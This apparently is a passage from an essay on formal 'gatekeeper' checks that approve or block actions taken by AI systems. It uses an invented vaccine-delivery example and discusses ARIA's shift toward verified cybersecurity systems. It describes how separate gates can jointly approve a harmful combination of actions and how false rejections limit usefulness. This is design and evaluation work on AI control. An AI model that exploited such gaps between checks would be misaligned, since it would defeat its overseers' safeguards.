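A task that crosses several fields is a harder test. Suppose a heatwave delays a vaccine delivery, and an AI system has to get the vaccine to patients before it expires. The system reroutes a lorry, buys replacement stock under the company's policy, changes the clinics' booking software and writes to persuade patients to come on a different day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gates falsely reject these four steps 2%, 5%, 1% and 60% of the time.

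If the refusals are independent and there is no fallback, the AI system completes the task 37% of the time. Perfect gatekeepers for the first three steps would raise this only to 40%. If a person writes to the patients instead of the AI system, the completion rate rises to 92%. One step in an unsuitable domain can therefore cancel most of the benefit of good gatekeepers elsewhere, unless somebody else can do that step.

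*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes this kind of division of labour. In its example, an AI system writes a program that defines the shape of a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing. A fixed geometric check determines whether the shape meets the formal requirements, and people judge separately whether the design is adequate. This works if a project needs only a few such judgements, but if half the steps need a person, the AI system will spend much of its time waiting.

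Separate gatekeepers can also approve actions that are dangerous in combination. Suppose the supply-chain gate allows the vaccines to go to a refrigerated warehouse, and the grid gate allows the warehouse's power to be cut at 17:00. Together these actions spoil the vaccines, though each is safe in its own gate's model, because the first model assumes steady power and the second assumes the warehouse can go without power for an hour.

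If the designers required the grid gate to treat every refrigerated warehouse as essential, the gate would protect the vaccines but also refuse harmless power cuts to empty warehouses. A joint model could distinguish the two cases, but it would be larger and would contain the uncertainties of both fields. The goal of Ammann's thesis is a common mathematical language in which engineers can combine models. Such a language would make joint models easier to build, but it wouldn't supply the missing data.

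Many narrow gatekeepers could therefore support wide use of AI without supporting a general-purpose agent that moves freely between fields. Ammann believes the necessary scientific understanding exists for more of the valuable domains than people might think. Nobody seems to have estimated how much of the work people want from AI falls within those domains.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's plans began with narrow demonstrations. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for about ten teams to prepare applications in safety-critical domains, and planned to spend another £8.4 million in a second phase. The call was part of a search for uses in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The University of Oxford reported in 2025 that nine teams would take part.

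In November 2025, ARIA dropped its separate machine-learning strand shortly before applications for the main grant closed. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have selected none of the applicants.

ARIA later cancelled the second phase of the applications too, although existing projects continued. The May 2026 thesis starts with cybersecurity and leaves energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices until the tools mature. It attributes the programme's new direction to faster AI progress and a lower chance of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. According to ARIA's programme page, the original demonstrations were meant to show a safer alternative to general-purpose chat access, but companies had meanwhile made high-risk AI openly available.

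None of these reasons concerns rejection rates, so the change of course isn't evidence of how often gatekeepers refused useful actions. The cancelled second phase might have produced some of the missing measurements.

Cybersecurity has many of the favourable features. ARIA (2026) describes the aim as mathematical proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification, which is easier for a program than for a supply chain. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall, a filter for internet traffic to places such as power stations. He chose information technology partly because feedback is much faster there. Engineers could replay recorded traffic through such a firewall and count the legitimate messages it blocks.

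ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Teams in its current funding round will work in eight-week cycles, and an outside partner will attack each verified system. These attacks can reveal false acceptances, but the teams would also have to test the systems with legitimate requests to find false rejections.

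None of the earlier application projects seems to have published a rejection rate. One of Oxford's projects aims to give quantitative guarantees for AI systems that manage business processes, and the other is developing safety specifications and test problems for grid devices. HASH spent 2025 on interviews, models and synthetic data, and planned its first industrial pilots for 2026.

HASH's route to deployment could eventually let researchers measure how often a gatekeeper would reject useful actions. Before the AI system took any action automatically, planners would approve or reject its recommendations, and the software would record their decisions and the results. If a gatekeeper checked the same recommendations without being able to block them, researchers could count how often it would have refused something the planners approved. Planners make mistakes too, so researchers would need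 the recorded results to tell which of those refusals were wrong.
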